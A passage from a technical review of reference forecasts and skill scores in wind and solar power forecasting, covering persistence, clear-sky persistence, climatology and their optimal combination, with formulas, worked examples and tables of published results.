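Much of that rise comes from persistence getting worse at longer horizons. If the 55% refers to RMSE, and the correlation between present and future output had fallen to about zero by then, persistence had an RMSE of 1.41s, where s is the standard deviation of output. The system's RMSE was 45% of that, or 0.64s. Its improvement over the farm's average output would then be 36%, still a large gain for a forecast two days ahead. Its improvement over the combined reference would be the same, because that reference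 equals the average when the correlation is zero. At the first horizons the combined reference would have been slightly harder to beat than persistence, and with a correlation of 0.95, the −10% would become −11%.

Madsen and colleagues called persistence an unfair comparison at long horizons, yet they plotted the Irish results against it. One likely reason is that most earlier wind studies had reported improvement over persistence, so readers could compare a new result with the old ones only if it used the same reference. The Irish case also showed how to apply the protocol, and persistence needs no fitting or explanation. Neither reason makes the 55% a good measure of the system's accuracy. Adding a second curve against the combined reference would have taken little extra work, since the training data already contained everything needed to compute that reference.

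ANEMOS researchers did draw that curve elsewhere. For the Danish wind farm Nøjsomhedsodde, with a maximum output of 5,175 kW, IDAE shows the RMSE of Prediktor, persistence, the mean and the 1998 reference up to 36 hours ahead. For the offshore farm Middelgrunden, near Copenhagen, it compares a neural-network model with persistence only, and the model was better at every horizon. The model's error hardly grew between 6 and 36 hours, so the gap between the curves widened almost entirely because persistence got worse.

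### The comparison across terrain

In the main comparison, all the systems used the same weather forecasts and farm data and were tested on a separate period. *Evaluation of Advanced Wind Power Forecasting Models*, a 2006 paper on the results, calls it the first comparison of advanced prediction systems. The six farms initially selected ranged from Tunø Knob, with ten turbines off the coast of Denmark, to Alaiz, a 33 MW farm at about 1,000 metres in the mountains of Navarre, Spain.

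Alaiz was the hardest farm to forecast, with the systems' MAEs at 24 hours between 20% and 35% of capacity. At Golagh, a 15 MW farm on an Irish hill, MAEs stayed between 10% and 16% and depended much less on the horizon. Systems that continually adjusted to new measurements generally did best, particularly in the first six hours, when the latest output is most informative. *A collection and categorization of open-source wind and wind power datasets* (Effenberger and Ludwig, 2022) summarises the results at a single horizon as errors from under 10% of capacity on flat terrain to over 35% on complex terrain.

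Readers need a reference to judge how poor an MAE of 35% is. If a farm's output were spread evenly between zero and full power, always forecasting half of capacity would give an MAE of 25%. Real farms' output isn't spread evenly, and the MAE of that forecast would be higher at a site that often switches between calm and full output. The weakest systems at Alaiz may have been no better than a constant forecast. IDAE's curves for Alaiz, Sotavento and Golagh can't be used to check this, because they are labelled only with model numbers and none is identified as a reference.

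This gap didn't matter for the question ANEMOS set out to answer. When two systems forecast the same hours at the same farm, the one with the smaller error also has the higher skill against any reference, so the choice of reference can't change their order. The choice does affect the size of the reported gain, and it matters when someone compares systems tested at different farms. Effenberger and Ludwig want researchers to avoid such comparisons by testing on the same public data, and they list more than forty open datasets.

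Persistence also served as the baseline for the money that forecasts are worth. IDAE describes a simulation of a wind farm selling in an electricity market:

| Basis of the farm's bids | Share of maximum revenue | Energy deviating from bids |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 79.1% | 74.6% |
| Advanced forecast | 87.0% | 40.6% |
| Probabilistic strategy, one model for the year | 89.1% | 45.7% |
| Probabilistic strategy, one model per season | 96.2% | 84.7% |
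| Perfect forecast | 100% | 0% |

The advanced forecast reduced the deviation by 46% compared with persistence. If the correlation at the relevant horizons was 0.3 and output was roughly normally distributed, the combined reference would have had a deviation of about 60%, and the advanced forecast would have reduced the deviation by about a third compared with it. The combined reference's effect on revenue is harder to estimate, because the most profitable strategy had the largest deviation. Its bids were chosen to reduce expected penalties, and a farm pays little or nothing for deviations that help to balance the grid.

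### Competitions and later reviews

The next large comparison was open to anyone and attracted hundreds of participants, who forecast either electricity demand or wind power (Hong, Pinson and Fan, 2014, *Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2012*). Pierre Pinson, a co-author of the 2005 protocol, helped organise it. The wind track used persistence as its benchmark, although it asked for forecasts up to 48 hours ahead. This did not affect the ranking, but the entries beat the benchmark by more than they would have beaten a fair reference.

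*EEM 2017 Forecast Competition*, a paper written for the wind power competition of the 2017 European Energy Market conference, proposes an autoregressive model as a different benchmark for ranking other methods. The simplest form of this model is the combined reference.

Messner and colleagues (2020) cite the 2005 protocol as one of the few works devoted to evaluating wind power forecasts. Their review covers far more measures than the protocol, including those for probabilistic forecasts, but is less specific about references. It names the long-term mean and persistence as the usual choices and does not mention the combined reference. Pinson also co-wrote this review, so unfamiliarity can't explain the omission.

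In their worked example, Messner and colleagues compare an existing system, which converts forecast wind speed into power by regression, with a proposed replacement that also uses wind direction. On one year of past data from the Australian farm, the replacement reduced the MAE from 13.6% to 13.3% of capacity, a skill of about 2%. They then simulated a live trial of both systems, in which the replacement's error was 12% lower than the existing system's in week 14 and 16% higher in week 23.

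To judge when the evidence was strong enough, they used the Diebold–Mariano test. Let d be the difference between the two systems' errors in a given hour, with mean d̄ over N hours. The test statistic is

DM = d̄ / √( (γ₀ + 2 Σ γ_k) / N )

where γ₀ is the variance of d and γ_k is its covariance with its own value k hours earlier. The sum allows for the similarity of errors in neighbouring hours. Without it, the evaluator would declare a winner too soon. After ten weeks the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large between two equally accurate systems, was 0.18. It was 0.005 after 15 weeks and 0.027 after 30.

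Scoring both systems against persistence would have made the difference harder to see. If the old system had a skill of 40% against persistence, a new system with 2% less error than the old one would have a skill of about 41%.

### Why persistence survived

The combined reference did not replace persistence in wind forecasting between 1998 and 2020. The evidence comes from three prominent works, the protocol's own demonstration, the 2012 competition and the 2020 review. It does not include a count of all papers, but a change of practice would be most visible in these works. In 2014, Dowell also described persistence as the standard.

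Forecasters already knew that persistence is weak at longer horizons. A December 2003 forecasting overview from NYISO, the New York grid operator, states that climatology typically beats persistence after about 12 to 18 hours, and that the standard of comparison shifts from persistence to climatology over that range. In the records from Denmark and New Zealand, climatology overtakes persistence at 11 to 13 hours.

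The best-supported reason in the literature for using persistence as the reference is that some users do something similar. Früh described operators who relied on persistence, and for them the improvement over persistence is the gain from buying a forecast. This reason holds for forecasts of the next few hours, though the combined reference would give nearly the same score there. It is weak for day-ahead forecasts, because an operator with a year of records could use the average instead.

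Convenience probably mattered more. Persistence requires one measurement, while the combined reference requires an average, a weight for each horizon and a training record, which a newly built farm doesn't have. Researchers who only wanted to rank models on the same data also had no reason to use a stricter reference, and it would have made improvements look smaller for those who wanted to advertise large ones.

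Later advice on reporting has focused on describing studies fully. *Evaluation Metrics for Wind Power Forecasts*, a 2022 review, lists what papers should report so that others can compare their results. If a paper names its reference and gives the RMSE of both forecasts and the standard deviation of the output, readers can recalculate the skill against climatology. If it also gives the correlation at each horizon, they can recalculate the skill against the combined reference.

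## Solar forecasting adopts clear-sky persistence, to 2018

Persistence was hard to beat for wind forecasts over the first few hours. It is much weaker for solar power because it misses the predictable change in output as the sun moves. Output rises through the morning and falls through the afternoon even when the cloud cover stays the same.

### A morning example

Solar forecasters often work with irradiance, the power of the sunlight falling on a surface, in watts per square metre (W/m²). Suppose a station measures 300 W/m² at 09:00 on a partly cloudy morning, when a cloudless sky would give 400 W/m². The clear-sky index k is the ratio of the two, 0.75. Clear-sky persistence assumes that this ratio will not change, and multiplies it by the clear-sky irradiance at the target time:

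k(t) = I(t) / I_clear(t)

forecast of I(t+h) = k(t) × I_clear(t+h)

Here, I is the measured irradiance, I_clear is the irradiance a model gives for a cloudless sky, and h is the forecast horizon. The table shows forecasts in W/m², issued at 09:00 for the next three hours.

| Hour | Clear sky | Measured | Plain persistence | Clear-sky persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 560 | 440 | 300 | 420 |
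| 11:00 | 680 | 476 | 300 | 510 |
| 12:00 | 760 | 608 | 300 | 570 |

The cloud cover hardly changes, and the measured index stays between 0.70 and 0.80. Plain persistence is still 140 W/m² too low at 10:00, 120 of it because the sun has climbed and 20 because the cloud has thinned slightly. Over the three hours, the RMSE is 220 W/m² for plain persistence and 32 W/m² for clear-sky persistence. A forecasting system with an RMSE of 40 W/m² would have a skill of 82% against plain persistence and minus 26% against clear-sky persistence.

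The gap is smaller over horizons of a few minutes and around noon, when clear-sky irradiance barely changes from one hour to the next.

### The clearness index

The clear-sky index requires a model of the cloudless atmosphere. *Global Horizontal Irradiance Clear Sky Models* (Reno, Hansen and Stein, 2012) reviews such models, which range from very simple to complex. They estimate irradiance from the sun's elevation, the altitude of the site, and conditions such as the aerosols and water vapour in the air.

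The clearness index avoids the need for such a model. It divides the measured irradiance by the irradiance at the top of the atmosphere, which follows from astronomy alone:

I_top = 1367 × (1 + 0.033 cos(2πj/365)) × cos θ

where j is the day of the year and θ is the angle between the sun and the vertical. The factor 1367 is the irradiance in W/m² on a surface facing the sun outside the atmosphere, and the bracket corrects for the changing distance between the Earth and the sun.

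A forecaster can persist this index in the same way, but the index does not account for the length of the sunlight's path through the air. Suppose a cloudless atmosphere lets through 60% of the sunlight in the early morning, when the path is long, and 75% at noon. Persisting the morning's clearness index would make the noon forecast 20% too low on a clear day. The clear-sky index would be 1 at both times.

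Lauret, Alonso-Suárez and colleagues (2022), in *Solar Forecasts Based on the Clear Sky Index or the Clearness Index*, compared persistence forecasts using each index at six sites, with hourly data and horizons of one to six hours. At Desert Rock, Nevada, the RMSE of persistence was about 20% higher with the clearness index than with the clear-sky index. At three tropical island sites with very changeable skies, the difference was within 3% either way, because clouds caused most of the error there.

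The choice of index therefore matters most where the weather is easiest to forecast. At Desert Rock, a model with 10% skill against clear-sky persistence would have about 25% skill against clearness-index persistence.

### Solar uncertainty and solar variability

Solar researchers knew about these methods before they agreed on one. Kostylev and Pavlovski (2011) complained that comparisons with persistence were common but poorly described. Some forecasters held the current value constant, some adjusted it for the time of day, some extended the recent trend, and some used long-term averages. They could apply any of these methods to plant output, irradiance or cloud cover.

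Kostylev and Pavlovski recommended a reference forecast that adjusts a recent irradiance measurement for the sun's position. They wanted it to be simple to compute but not too easy to beat, and warned that a very advanced "persistence" model would be impractical as a benchmark.

In the same year Ricardo Marquez and Carlos Coimbra proposed a skill metric that favoured the same kind of reference. Their conference paper, *A Novel Metric for Evaluation of Solar Forecasting Models*, argued that RMSE and correlation can mislead because they do not show how variable the irradiance was during the test. They divided the uncertainty of a forecast by the variability of the irradiance. Coimbra, Kleissl and Marquez presented the approach in *Overview of Solar-Forecasting Methods and a Metric for Accuracy Evaluation*, part of a 2013 handbook on solar forecasting.

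Let f be the forecast for time t+h. The two quantities are

U = √( (1/N) Σ ((f − I(t+h)) / I_clear(t+h))² )

V = √( (1/N) Σ (k(t+h) − k(t))² )

and the skill is

s = 1 − U/V

U is the RMSE of the forecast after dividing each error by the clear-sky irradiance. V is the typical change in the clear-sky index over the forecast horizon.

V is also the error of clear-sky persistence. The forecast is k(t) × I_clear(t+h) and the measured value is k(t+h) × I_clear(t+h), so the error divided by the clear-sky irradiance is k(t) − k(t+h). The ratio U/V therefore compares a forecast with clear-sky persistence, although V is defined without a reference forecast. Many later solar papers used the simpler formula 1 − RMSE_f/RMSE_r, with clear-sky persistence as the reference and both errors in W/m².

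The two versions weight the hours differently. U and V count an index error of 0.1 equally at any time of day. RMSE in W/m² gives much more weight to the middle of the day, when an index error of 0.1 may mean 80 W/m² instead of 20. The versions agree exactly if the forecast reduces the mean square error of clear-sky persistence by the same proportion at every level of clear-sky irradiance.

Suppose half the test hours have a clear-sky irradiance of 200 W/m² and half have 800 W/m², and the clear-sky index always changes by 0.2. A forecast that halves the error of persistence in every hour has a skill of 50% by both formulas. If a forecast halves the error only in the bright hours and matches persistence in the others, U is 0.158 and V is 0.2, so s = 1 − U/V is 21%. Its RMSE is 63 W/m², against 117 W/m² for persistence, so its skill calculated from RMSE is 46%.

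The 46% is more informative for a plant owner because bright hours produce most of the electricity. The U/V version also gives great weight to the hours around sunrise and sunset, when clear-sky irradiance is low and instruments are least accurate.

The evaluator must also calculate V over the same interval as the forecast horizon. Researchers often report the variability of a site from one time step to the next, such as ten minutes. Using that figure to score an hour-ahead forecast would understate the error of persistence, and therefore the forecast's skill.

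Marquez and Coimbra described their metric as independent of the time window, but a method's skill can still vary with the forecast horizon. In *Intra-day solar irradiation forecast using RLS filters and satellite images*, Marchesoni-Acland and Alonso-Suárez (2020) tested a model that combined ground measurements with satellite images at seven stations in Uruguay and southern Brazil. Its skill against clear-sky persistence was 16% at 10 minutes, 24% at 30 minutes and 19% at two hours.

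### One name for several references

Most papers call clear-sky persistence "smart persistence" and use "persistence" for holding the irradiance constant. Paletta, Hu and colleagues (2021) define the terms this way in *SPIN* and describe smart persistence as the most common baseline. *Single-stage joint diffusion of sky images and clear-sky index* (2026) uses the same definition.

Other papers use the same words differently. *Short-term forecasting of solar irradiance without local telemetry* (2019) calls clear-sky persistence "persistence". Marchesoni-Acland and Alonso-Suárez do the same, and use "smart persistence" for the average of several recent clear-sky indices. They trace that usage to a 2016 paper by David and colleagues, who averaged as many past values as there were time steps in the forecast horizon. A skill of 10% "over persistence" could therefore be measured against any of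 these reference forecasts.

For each horizon and station, Marchesoni-Acland and Alonso-Suárez tried many numbers of values to average and kept the one with the lowest RMSE. The next table compares this optimised average with ordinary clear-sky persistence, using ten-minute data averaged over their seven stations. The RMSEs are percentages of mean irradiance. The last two columns give the skill of the same autoregressive model, which forecasts from the last five clear-sky indices.

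| Horizon | RMSE, last index | RMSE, best average | Skill against last index | Skill against best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20.9% | 20.5% | 7.4% | 5.7% |
| 30 minutes | 27.0% | 25.3% | 10.0% | 3.9% |
| 1 hour | 30.8% | 29.0% | 9.9% | 4.3% |
| 2 hours | 36.5% | 34.8% | 10.6% | 6.3% |
| 3 hours | 41.5% | 39.8% | 12.4% | 8.7% |

The optimised average is only 2% to 6% more accurate than the last index, but using it as the reference removes more than half of the model's apparent skill at 30 minutes and one hour, because that skill is also small. At 30 minutes, the skill of a simpler model, which uses only the latest index, falls from 5.1% to minus 1.3%.

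Averaging helps because a single ten-minute reading may catch a passing cloud or a brief gap between clouds. The optimised average also benefits from hindsight, since the evaluators chose its length using the test data.

In day-ahead studies, "smart persistence" often uses an index from an earlier day. Khan and colleagues carried over the index from 48 hours earlier, and it did no better than plain persistence at their plant in Porto because the sun follows almost the same path on both days. Even around the equinoxes, when the sun's height at noon changes fastest, the clear-sky irradiance at noon there changes by only about 1% in two days. The clear-sky correction therefore makes almost no difference over two days, although it makes a large one over three hours of a morning.

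Day-ahead persistence can be hard to beat, however. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of GFS day-ahead solar irradiance forecasts in China*, found it more accurate than uncorrected forecasts from GFS, the US global weather model. GFS forecasts corrected with machine learning were more accurate than either.

### The clear-sky model

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Methods for Irradiance Estimation from Sky Images* (2025) counts hundreds of clear-sky models in the literature, so two studies that use clear-sky persistence rarely have exactly the same reference forecast. *NICEk Metrics* (2025), which proposes new solar error measures, lists dependence on arbitrary baselines as a weakness of skill scores.

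Published measurements suggest that the choice among established clear-sky models has little effect on forecast error. In *Choice of clear-sky model in solar forecasting* (2020), Dazhi Yang compared the simple Ineichen-Perez model, the more complex McClear and the most comprehensive, REST2, and found that the resulting forecasts had similar RMSEs. Yang recommended McClear because a web service provides its values worldwide.

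The formula explains part of this result. If a model is 10% too high all day, the clear-sky index is 9% too low, and multiplying by the clear-sky value at the target time cancels the error exactly. The error matters only if it changes between the measurement and the target time. A model that is 10% too high at 09:00 and correct at noon makes the noon forecast 9% too low. This can happen when a model misjudges the haze, because haze dims the light more when the sun is low. The clearness index fails at clear sites for the same reason, since using it amounts to using a clear-sky model without an atmosphere.

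Yang also tested whether any of the models produced a stationary clear-sky index, and none did. The index's statistical properties changed slowly with the clear-sky irradiance, so an average or correlation calculated over all daylight hours only approximates the values for the morning or midday.

### Night, low sun and bright clouds

At night the clear-sky index is zero divided by zero, so evaluators have to decide how to treat those hours. If they count them as correct forecasts of zero for both the model and the reference, the skill score does not change, but both RMSEs fall, by 29% when there are as many night hours as day hours.

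Low sun is harder to handle. Suppose a station measures 2 W/m² of twilight when the clear-sky model gives 0.2 W/m². The index is then 10, and a forecast for a time when the clear-sky irradiance is 400 W/m² would be 4,000 W/m², about three times the irradiance outside the atmosphere. *Single-stage joint diffusion* reduces the error by never dividing by less than 1 W/m². The index would be 2 and the forecast 800 W/m², which is still far too high.

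Many researchers remove these hours instead. Marchesoni-Acland and Alonso-Suárez, Lauret and colleagues, and Paletta and colleagues all drop data from when the sun is less than 10° above the horizon. Marchesoni-Acland and Alonso-Suárez say the dropped data account for about 1% of the year's solar energy. They call the filter standard and justify it on the grounds that instruments have larger relative errors when the sun is low.

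The filter has two opposing effects on the RMSE of the reference. Low-sun hours have small errors in W/m², so removing them as target times raises the RMSE of every method. Removing them as starting points excludes the worst clear-sky persistence forecasts, which lowers the RMSE of the reference and makes it harder to beat. Lauret and colleagues do not report results without the filter, so the net effect at their sites is unknown.

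The filter also changes which hours a score covers. If the sun is above 10° from 08:00 to 16:00 on a winter day, the first forecast based on a valid measurement starts at 08:00. Forecasts five hours ahead can cover only 13:00 to 16:00, while forecasts one hour ahead cover 09:00 to 16:00. Part of any difference in skill between these horizons may therefore come from the time of day.

Clouds can also push the clear-sky index above 1, usually briefly, when sunlight reflected from their edges adds to the direct beam. If the index is 1.2 when the forecast is made, clear-sky persistence predicts 20% more irradiance than a cloudless sky would give, at every horizon. Marchesoni-Acland and Alonso-Suárez discarded observations with an index above 1.35, as part of a filter that removed 0.1% to 0.2% of their data.

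### Averaging interval

Short bursts of sun or shade affect longer averages less. With one-minute averages of irradiance from the SIRTA observatory near Paris, Paletta and colleagues found that clear-sky persistence had an RMSE of 146 W/m² ten minutes ahead. Marchesoni-Acland and Alonso-Suárez quote a 2014 result from Dambreville and colleagues, who used 15-minute data from the same observatory and found an RMSE of 118 W/m² for persistence 30 minutes ahead. This error was 19% lower, although the horizon was three times as long. The studies covered different years and may have selected different days, so averaging may not explain the whole difference.

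The interval also affects which simple method is most accurate. Alonso-Suárez, Aicardi and Marchesoni-Acland (2022), in *Analysis of persistence-based solar irradiance forecasting benchmarks*, compared references at four South American sites. With ten-minute data, averaging recent indices was more accurate than using only the latest one. With hourly data, averaging did not improve the RMSE, because an hourly value already smooths out passing clouds and the value before it is an hour older.

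This would make clear-sky persistence easier to beat at short intervals. Across the literature, however, Nguyen and Müsgens found higher skill scores at longer intervals, and the effect was highly significant for intra-day forecasts. Skill may be higher at longer intervals because averaging removes brief fluctuations that no model can forecast and that otherwise hide a model's advantage over the reference.

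### Irradiance and plant output

To score a power forecast, an evaluator can instead persist an index of the plant's output, which is the measured power divided by the power the plant would deliver under a clear sky. This index can differ from the irradiance index at the same moment.

One reason is the inverter, which converts the panels' direct current into alternating current for the grid and limits the plant's output. For example, a plant limited to 100 kW might have panels that could produce 120 kW at noon under a clear sky. Under thin cloud that lets through 90% of the light, they could produce 108 kW, so the plant would still deliver 100 kW. The power index would be 1 and the irradiance index 0.9. If the clear-sky output at 16:00 is 70 kW, the power index gives a forecast of 70 kW for that time and the irradiance index gives 63 kW, which is correct if the cloud stays the same.

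The power index works better when part of the plant is out of service, because it carries the lost output into the forecast, whereas an irradiance sensor does not detect the loss.

The accuracy of persistence also depends on the source of the measurement. Kostylev and Pavlovski reported that persistence from satellite images could be more accurate than persistence from a ground sensor, because an image covers the surrounding area rather than a single point.

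### Clear-sky persistence at longer horizons

Clear-sky persistence corrects for the sun's path but still has the problem that wind researchers described in 1998. It assumes that the latest cloud conditions will last, so its error grows with the horizon in the same way. The error is V = s√(2(1 − r)), where s and r now describe the clear-sky index.

In the South American data, the average clear-sky index became more accurate than any average of recent values about four hours and 20 minutes ahead. At that lead time, the RMSE was 47.3% of mean irradiance for clear-sky persistence, 44.5% for the best simple average, and 40.1% for an autoregressive model using only the latest index. The autoregressive model, which has the same form as the combined reference, therefore had a skill of 15% against clear-sky persistence.

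The result depends on the error measure. Using MAE, Alonso-Suárez and colleagues found clear-sky persistence competitive up to about three hours ahead and climatology a poor choice at every horizon. A likely reason is that the clear-sky index often stays close to 1 in settled clear weather, so persistence is almost exactly right, while the average, which includes cloudy days, is too low.

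## The combined reference recommended for solar, 2019 to 2026

By 2018 solar forecasters could correct persistence for the sun's path, but each research group still chose its own reference. Dazhi Yang, then at Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research, described the result in AIP Publishing's news release *New Standard of Reference for Assessing Solar Forecast Proposed* (2019): "all papers claim superiority, which is clearly not possible." The papers used different data, places and time scales, so nobody could compare their results without a common reference.

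Suppose the latest usable measurement has a correlation of 0.1 with tomorrow's cloudiness. One paper reports a skill of 30% against persistence, and another reports 15% against climatology. If s is the standard deviation, the first model has an RMSE of 0.94s and the second has an RMSE of 0.85s, so the second is more accurate even though its reported skill is half as large.

### Yang's two papers of 2019

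In *Standard of reference in operational day-ahead deterministic solar forecasting* (2019), Yang compared climatology, persistence and their linear combination as references for day-ahead forecasts of hourly irradiance. The comparison used one year of measurements from 32 Baseline Surface Radiation Network sites around the world. Yang followed Murphy's rule of using the most accurate naive method as the reference and recommended the linear combination.

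*Making reference solar forecasts with climatology, persistence, and their optimal convex combination* (2019), a short note, followed two months later. It derives the general relationship between the three methods and uses r, the autocorrelation at the forecast horizon, as the main guide for choosing among them. The mathematics is the same as in the wind literature. When r is 0.9, the RMSE of the combined reference is 2.5% below that of persistence. When r is 0.1, it is 0.5% below that of climatology. The combination improves much on the better of the two simple methods only at intermediate values of r. At very short and very long horizons, its main benefit is that the evaluator doesn't have to decide when to switch from one simple method to the other.

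In the day-ahead study, according to AIP Publishing, Yang found the combined reference best for assessing a forecast's reliability. But a form of persistence that follows hourly changes in the weather was better at telling different forecasting situations apart.

The formulas suggest why. If r is 0.5, then on days when persistence forecasts a clear-sky index 0.2 above average, the measured index averages only 0.1 above. The combined reference forecasts 0.1 above for those days, so it is right on average. On days when the measured index is 0.2 above average, persistence forecasts 0.1 above on average and the combined reference only 0.05, so persistence separates bright days from dull ones more clearly. The combined reference has a low squared error because its forecasts stay closer to the average.

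### Applying the combination to the clear-sky index

Irradiance itself has a strong daily cycle, so solar forecasters combine persistence and climatology on the clear-sky index k, and then multiply by the clear-sky irradiance at the target time:

forecast of k(t+h) = r_h k(t) + (1 − r_h) k_mean

forecast of I(t+h) = forecast of k(t+h) × I_clear(t+h)

k_mean is the average index in past data, and r_h is the correlation between index values h apart. On the partly cloudy morning described earlier, the index at 09:00 was 0.75 and the clear-sky irradiance at noon was 760 W/m². If the average index is 0.65 and the correlation over three hours is 0.7, the forecast index is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.65, or 0.72, and the noon forecast is 547 W/m². Clear-sky persistence gives 570 W/m², and the measured value was 608 W/m². Persistence was closer that day because the sky had brightened, but the combined reference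 has the lower error over many such mornings.

The weight minimises the squared error of the index, but most solar papers report RMSE in W/m², which counts midday errors more heavily. The best weight for midday may differ from the best weight for the whole day. The combination is therefore never worse than persistence when errors are measured on the index, but this holds only approximately for irradiance.

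A textbook persistence forecast for the day ahead copies today's value at the same hour, but that value may not exist yet when the forecast is submitted. *Model Estimation for Solar Generation Forecasting using Cloud Cover Data* (2019) describes the usual timetable, in which the forecaster submits at 6 am for the whole of the next day, 19 to 42 hours ahead. Today's noon value is not available at 6 am, so Khan and colleagues used a 48-hour lag in Porto. A forecaster who submits at midnight can use a 24-hour lag.

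An evaluator who uses a 24-hour lag for a 6 am forecast lets the reference use data that a real forecaster would not have, which understates the model's skill. Suppose the correlation of the index is 0.4 over 24 hours and 0.25 over 48, and a model's RMSE is 0.6 times the standard deviation of the index. Its skill against persistence is 45% with the 24-hour lag and 51% with the 48-hour lag. Against the combined reference, it is 35% and 38%. The difference is smaller because the combined reference gives persistence less weight as the data get older.

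### The 2020 recommendation and its caveats

The proposal gained wide support in 2020. Yang and colleagues, a group of 33 researchers that included Carlos Coimbra, Philippe Lauret and Cyril Voyant, wrote that solar verification was still far from standardised despite several attempts. They recommended Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler's framework, which examines the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, or how often each forecast value occurs with each measured value. This distribution shows several qualities of the forecasts, including their reliability and their ability to distinguish between situations. To summarise overall skill in one number, the group highly recommended the RMSE skill score against the combined reference.

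They expected this score to allow comparisons between models, places and periods, but only "with appropriate caveats". One reason for caution is that the combined reference accounts for how much and how quickly the clear-sky index varies, but not for how predictable the changes are. For example, two sites could have the same standard deviation, s, and the same day-ahead correlation of 0.3, which would give the reference an RMSE of 0.95s at both. At one site the clouds might come with large weather fronts, which weather models forecast well, while at the other they might be small clouds that form on hot afternoons. The same forecasting system might then have an RMSE of 0.5s at the first site and 0.8s at the second. Its skill would be 48% at the first and 16% at the second, although the forecaster did equally good work at both.

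An evaluator could reduce this effect by replacing the perfect forecast in the skill formula with an estimate of the smallest achievable error. If this error were 0.4s at the site with fronts and 0.7s at the other, the scores would be 82% and 61%. However, the estimate would be uncertain and might differ between papers.

Nguyen and Müsgens reached a similar view from their survey of published results. They wrote that skill scores remove much of the difference between data sets, but that readers should account for the rest when they compare forecasts. They also supported a consensus on using the combination of clear-sky persistence and climatology as the reference.

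### A test at four South American sites

Alonso-Suárez and colleagues tested the recommendation at their four sites in the Pampa Húmeda, a South American region where irradiance is moderately variable. They scored each reference on measurements from 2020. For the methods that need past data, they estimated the parameters once from 2019 data and once from 2020 data, and the results differed only slightly.

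A comparison with a regression on the last five values of the clear-sky index tested how hard the combined reference was to beat. With hourly data, the combined reference had almost the same RMSE as the regression and a lower RMSE than every other simple method at all horizons. With ten-minute data, it was still the best simple method, although an average of recent indices was about as accurate for the first hour and the regression was slightly better at the shortest horizons.

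Four extra past values therefore add little once a forecaster knows the latest value and the long-run average. In other studies, a model that clearly improves on the combined reference in RMSE at such a site would probably improve on a small regression too. An improvement over persistence alone would not be enough to show this.

The ranking was different for MAE, with clear-sky persistence competitive for about the first three hours. With ten-minute data, averaging recent indices gave the lowest MAE, with the number of indices chosen separately for each horizon.

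The combined reference loses its advantage because its weight minimises squared error. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes, and the forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is their median. Suppose the sky is clear, with an index of 1, and there is a 70% chance that it will stay clear and a 30% chance that the index will fall to 0.5. The mean is 0.85 and the median is 1. Forecasting 0.85 gives an RMSE of 0.23 and an MAE of 0.21. Persistence forecasts 1, which gives a higher RMSE of 0.27 but a lower MAE of 0.15.

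Hourly data from Ajaccio, in Corsica, have the same pattern. In *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, Voyant, Yang and four co-authors compared persistence of the clear-sky index, the combined reference and several alternatives. One alternative was the plain average of four forecasts: persistence, the combined reference, a version of the combined reference that also uses an earlier measurement, and exponential smoothing, which weights recent values more than older ones. The table lists errors as a percentage of mean irradiance.

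| Horizon | Persistence, RMSE | Combined, RMSE | Average of four, RMSE | Persistence, MAE | Combined, MAE | Average of four, MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 22.1 | 21.3 | 20.5 | 11.9 | 13.9 | 12.4 |
| 3 hours | 40.2 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 21.7 | 20.7 | 19.5 |
| 6 hours | 55.0 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 29.3 | 23.1 | 23.2 |
| 10 hours | 49.3 | 34.8 | 36.3 | 29.2 | 23.9 | 24.0 |

A model with an MAE of 13% one hour ahead would have a skill of 6% against the combined reference and minus 9% against persistence. From three hours ahead onwards, the combined reference is better than persistence by both measures.

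In the same test, climatology had an RMSE of about 71% at every horizon, twice that of the combined reference at ten hours. The errors of persistence and the combined reference at ten hours imply a correlation of almost exactly zero, and with no correlation the combined reference forecasts the average clear-sky index. The 71% is therefore probably the error of a forecast of average irradiance that ignores the sun's position. A model with an RMSE of 30% at ten hours would have a skill of 58% against that climatology and 14% against the combined reference.

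### Forecasts that minimise another error

The conflict between error measures led Yang to qualify the 2020 recommendation. Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, argued that requiring an RMSE skill score in every study is unfair to forecasts designed to minimise MAE. A fair MAE skill score needs a combined reference fitted to minimise MAE, because the recommended weight minimises squared error. However, readers could not compare that score with the RMSE skill scores in other papers.

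Their solution uses the correlation ρ between forecasts and measurements. Suppose an evaluator corrects a forecast by multiplying it by a constant and adding another constant, choosing both to minimise squared error. The RMSE of the corrected forecast is s√(1 − ρ²). The combined reference is persistence after the same correction, so its RMSE is s√(1 − r²). The potential RMSE skill is therefore

potential skill = 1 − √( (1 − ρ²) / (1 − r²) )

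They illustrated the score with day-ahead power forecasts from 32,400 chains of physical models, each of which converts a weather forecast into solar output in a different way. Over a full year, the chain with the lowest RMSE had an ordinary skill of 36.1%, compared with 33.7% for the chain with the lowest MAE. Their potential skills were 36.4% and 36.1%, respectively. Most of the gap in ordinary skill came from how each chain scaled its output, which a user could easily change.

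The correction also hides real faults. A forecast that is always far too high can have a high correlation, and so a high potential skill, but an operator who used it unchanged would lose money because of the bias. Mayer and Yang therefore call the score a measure of potential rather than actual skill. They recommend it for papers whose forecasts minimise something other than squared error. They also note that no measure suits every user. China's regional grids, for example, apply four different penalty schemes to solar forecast errors.

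### A reference that follows the daily cycle

The combined reference for solar needs a clear-sky model. Voyant, Banes and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry-Constrained Forecasting of Periodically Correlated Energy Processes*, proposed references that work directly on irradiance or any other quantity with a daily cycle. The simplest is a weighted average of the current value and the value at the target hour one day earlier:

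forecast of I(t+h) = w I(t) + (1 − w) I(t + h − 24 hours)

w = (1 + r) / 2

where r is the correlation between the current time of day and the target time. If r is 1, the forecast is plain persistence. If r is 0, the two values get equal weight.

Voyant and colleagues first tested it on 100 artificial series. Each series follows the positive half of a sine wave, like irradiance from sunrise to sunset, with zeros in between and a cycle of 10 to 50 time steps. Random noise dims it by varying amounts. The blend and its more general version were the most accurate methods one and three steps ahead, but their lead was statistically significant only at one step. At six steps, persistence of the ratio to the known cycle, the equivalent of clear-sky persistence, was the most accurate, ahead of repeating the previous cycle. At nine steps, a version of the combined reference was the most accurate. Because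 the cycle in these series is known exactly, they treat the ranking as specific to the experiment.

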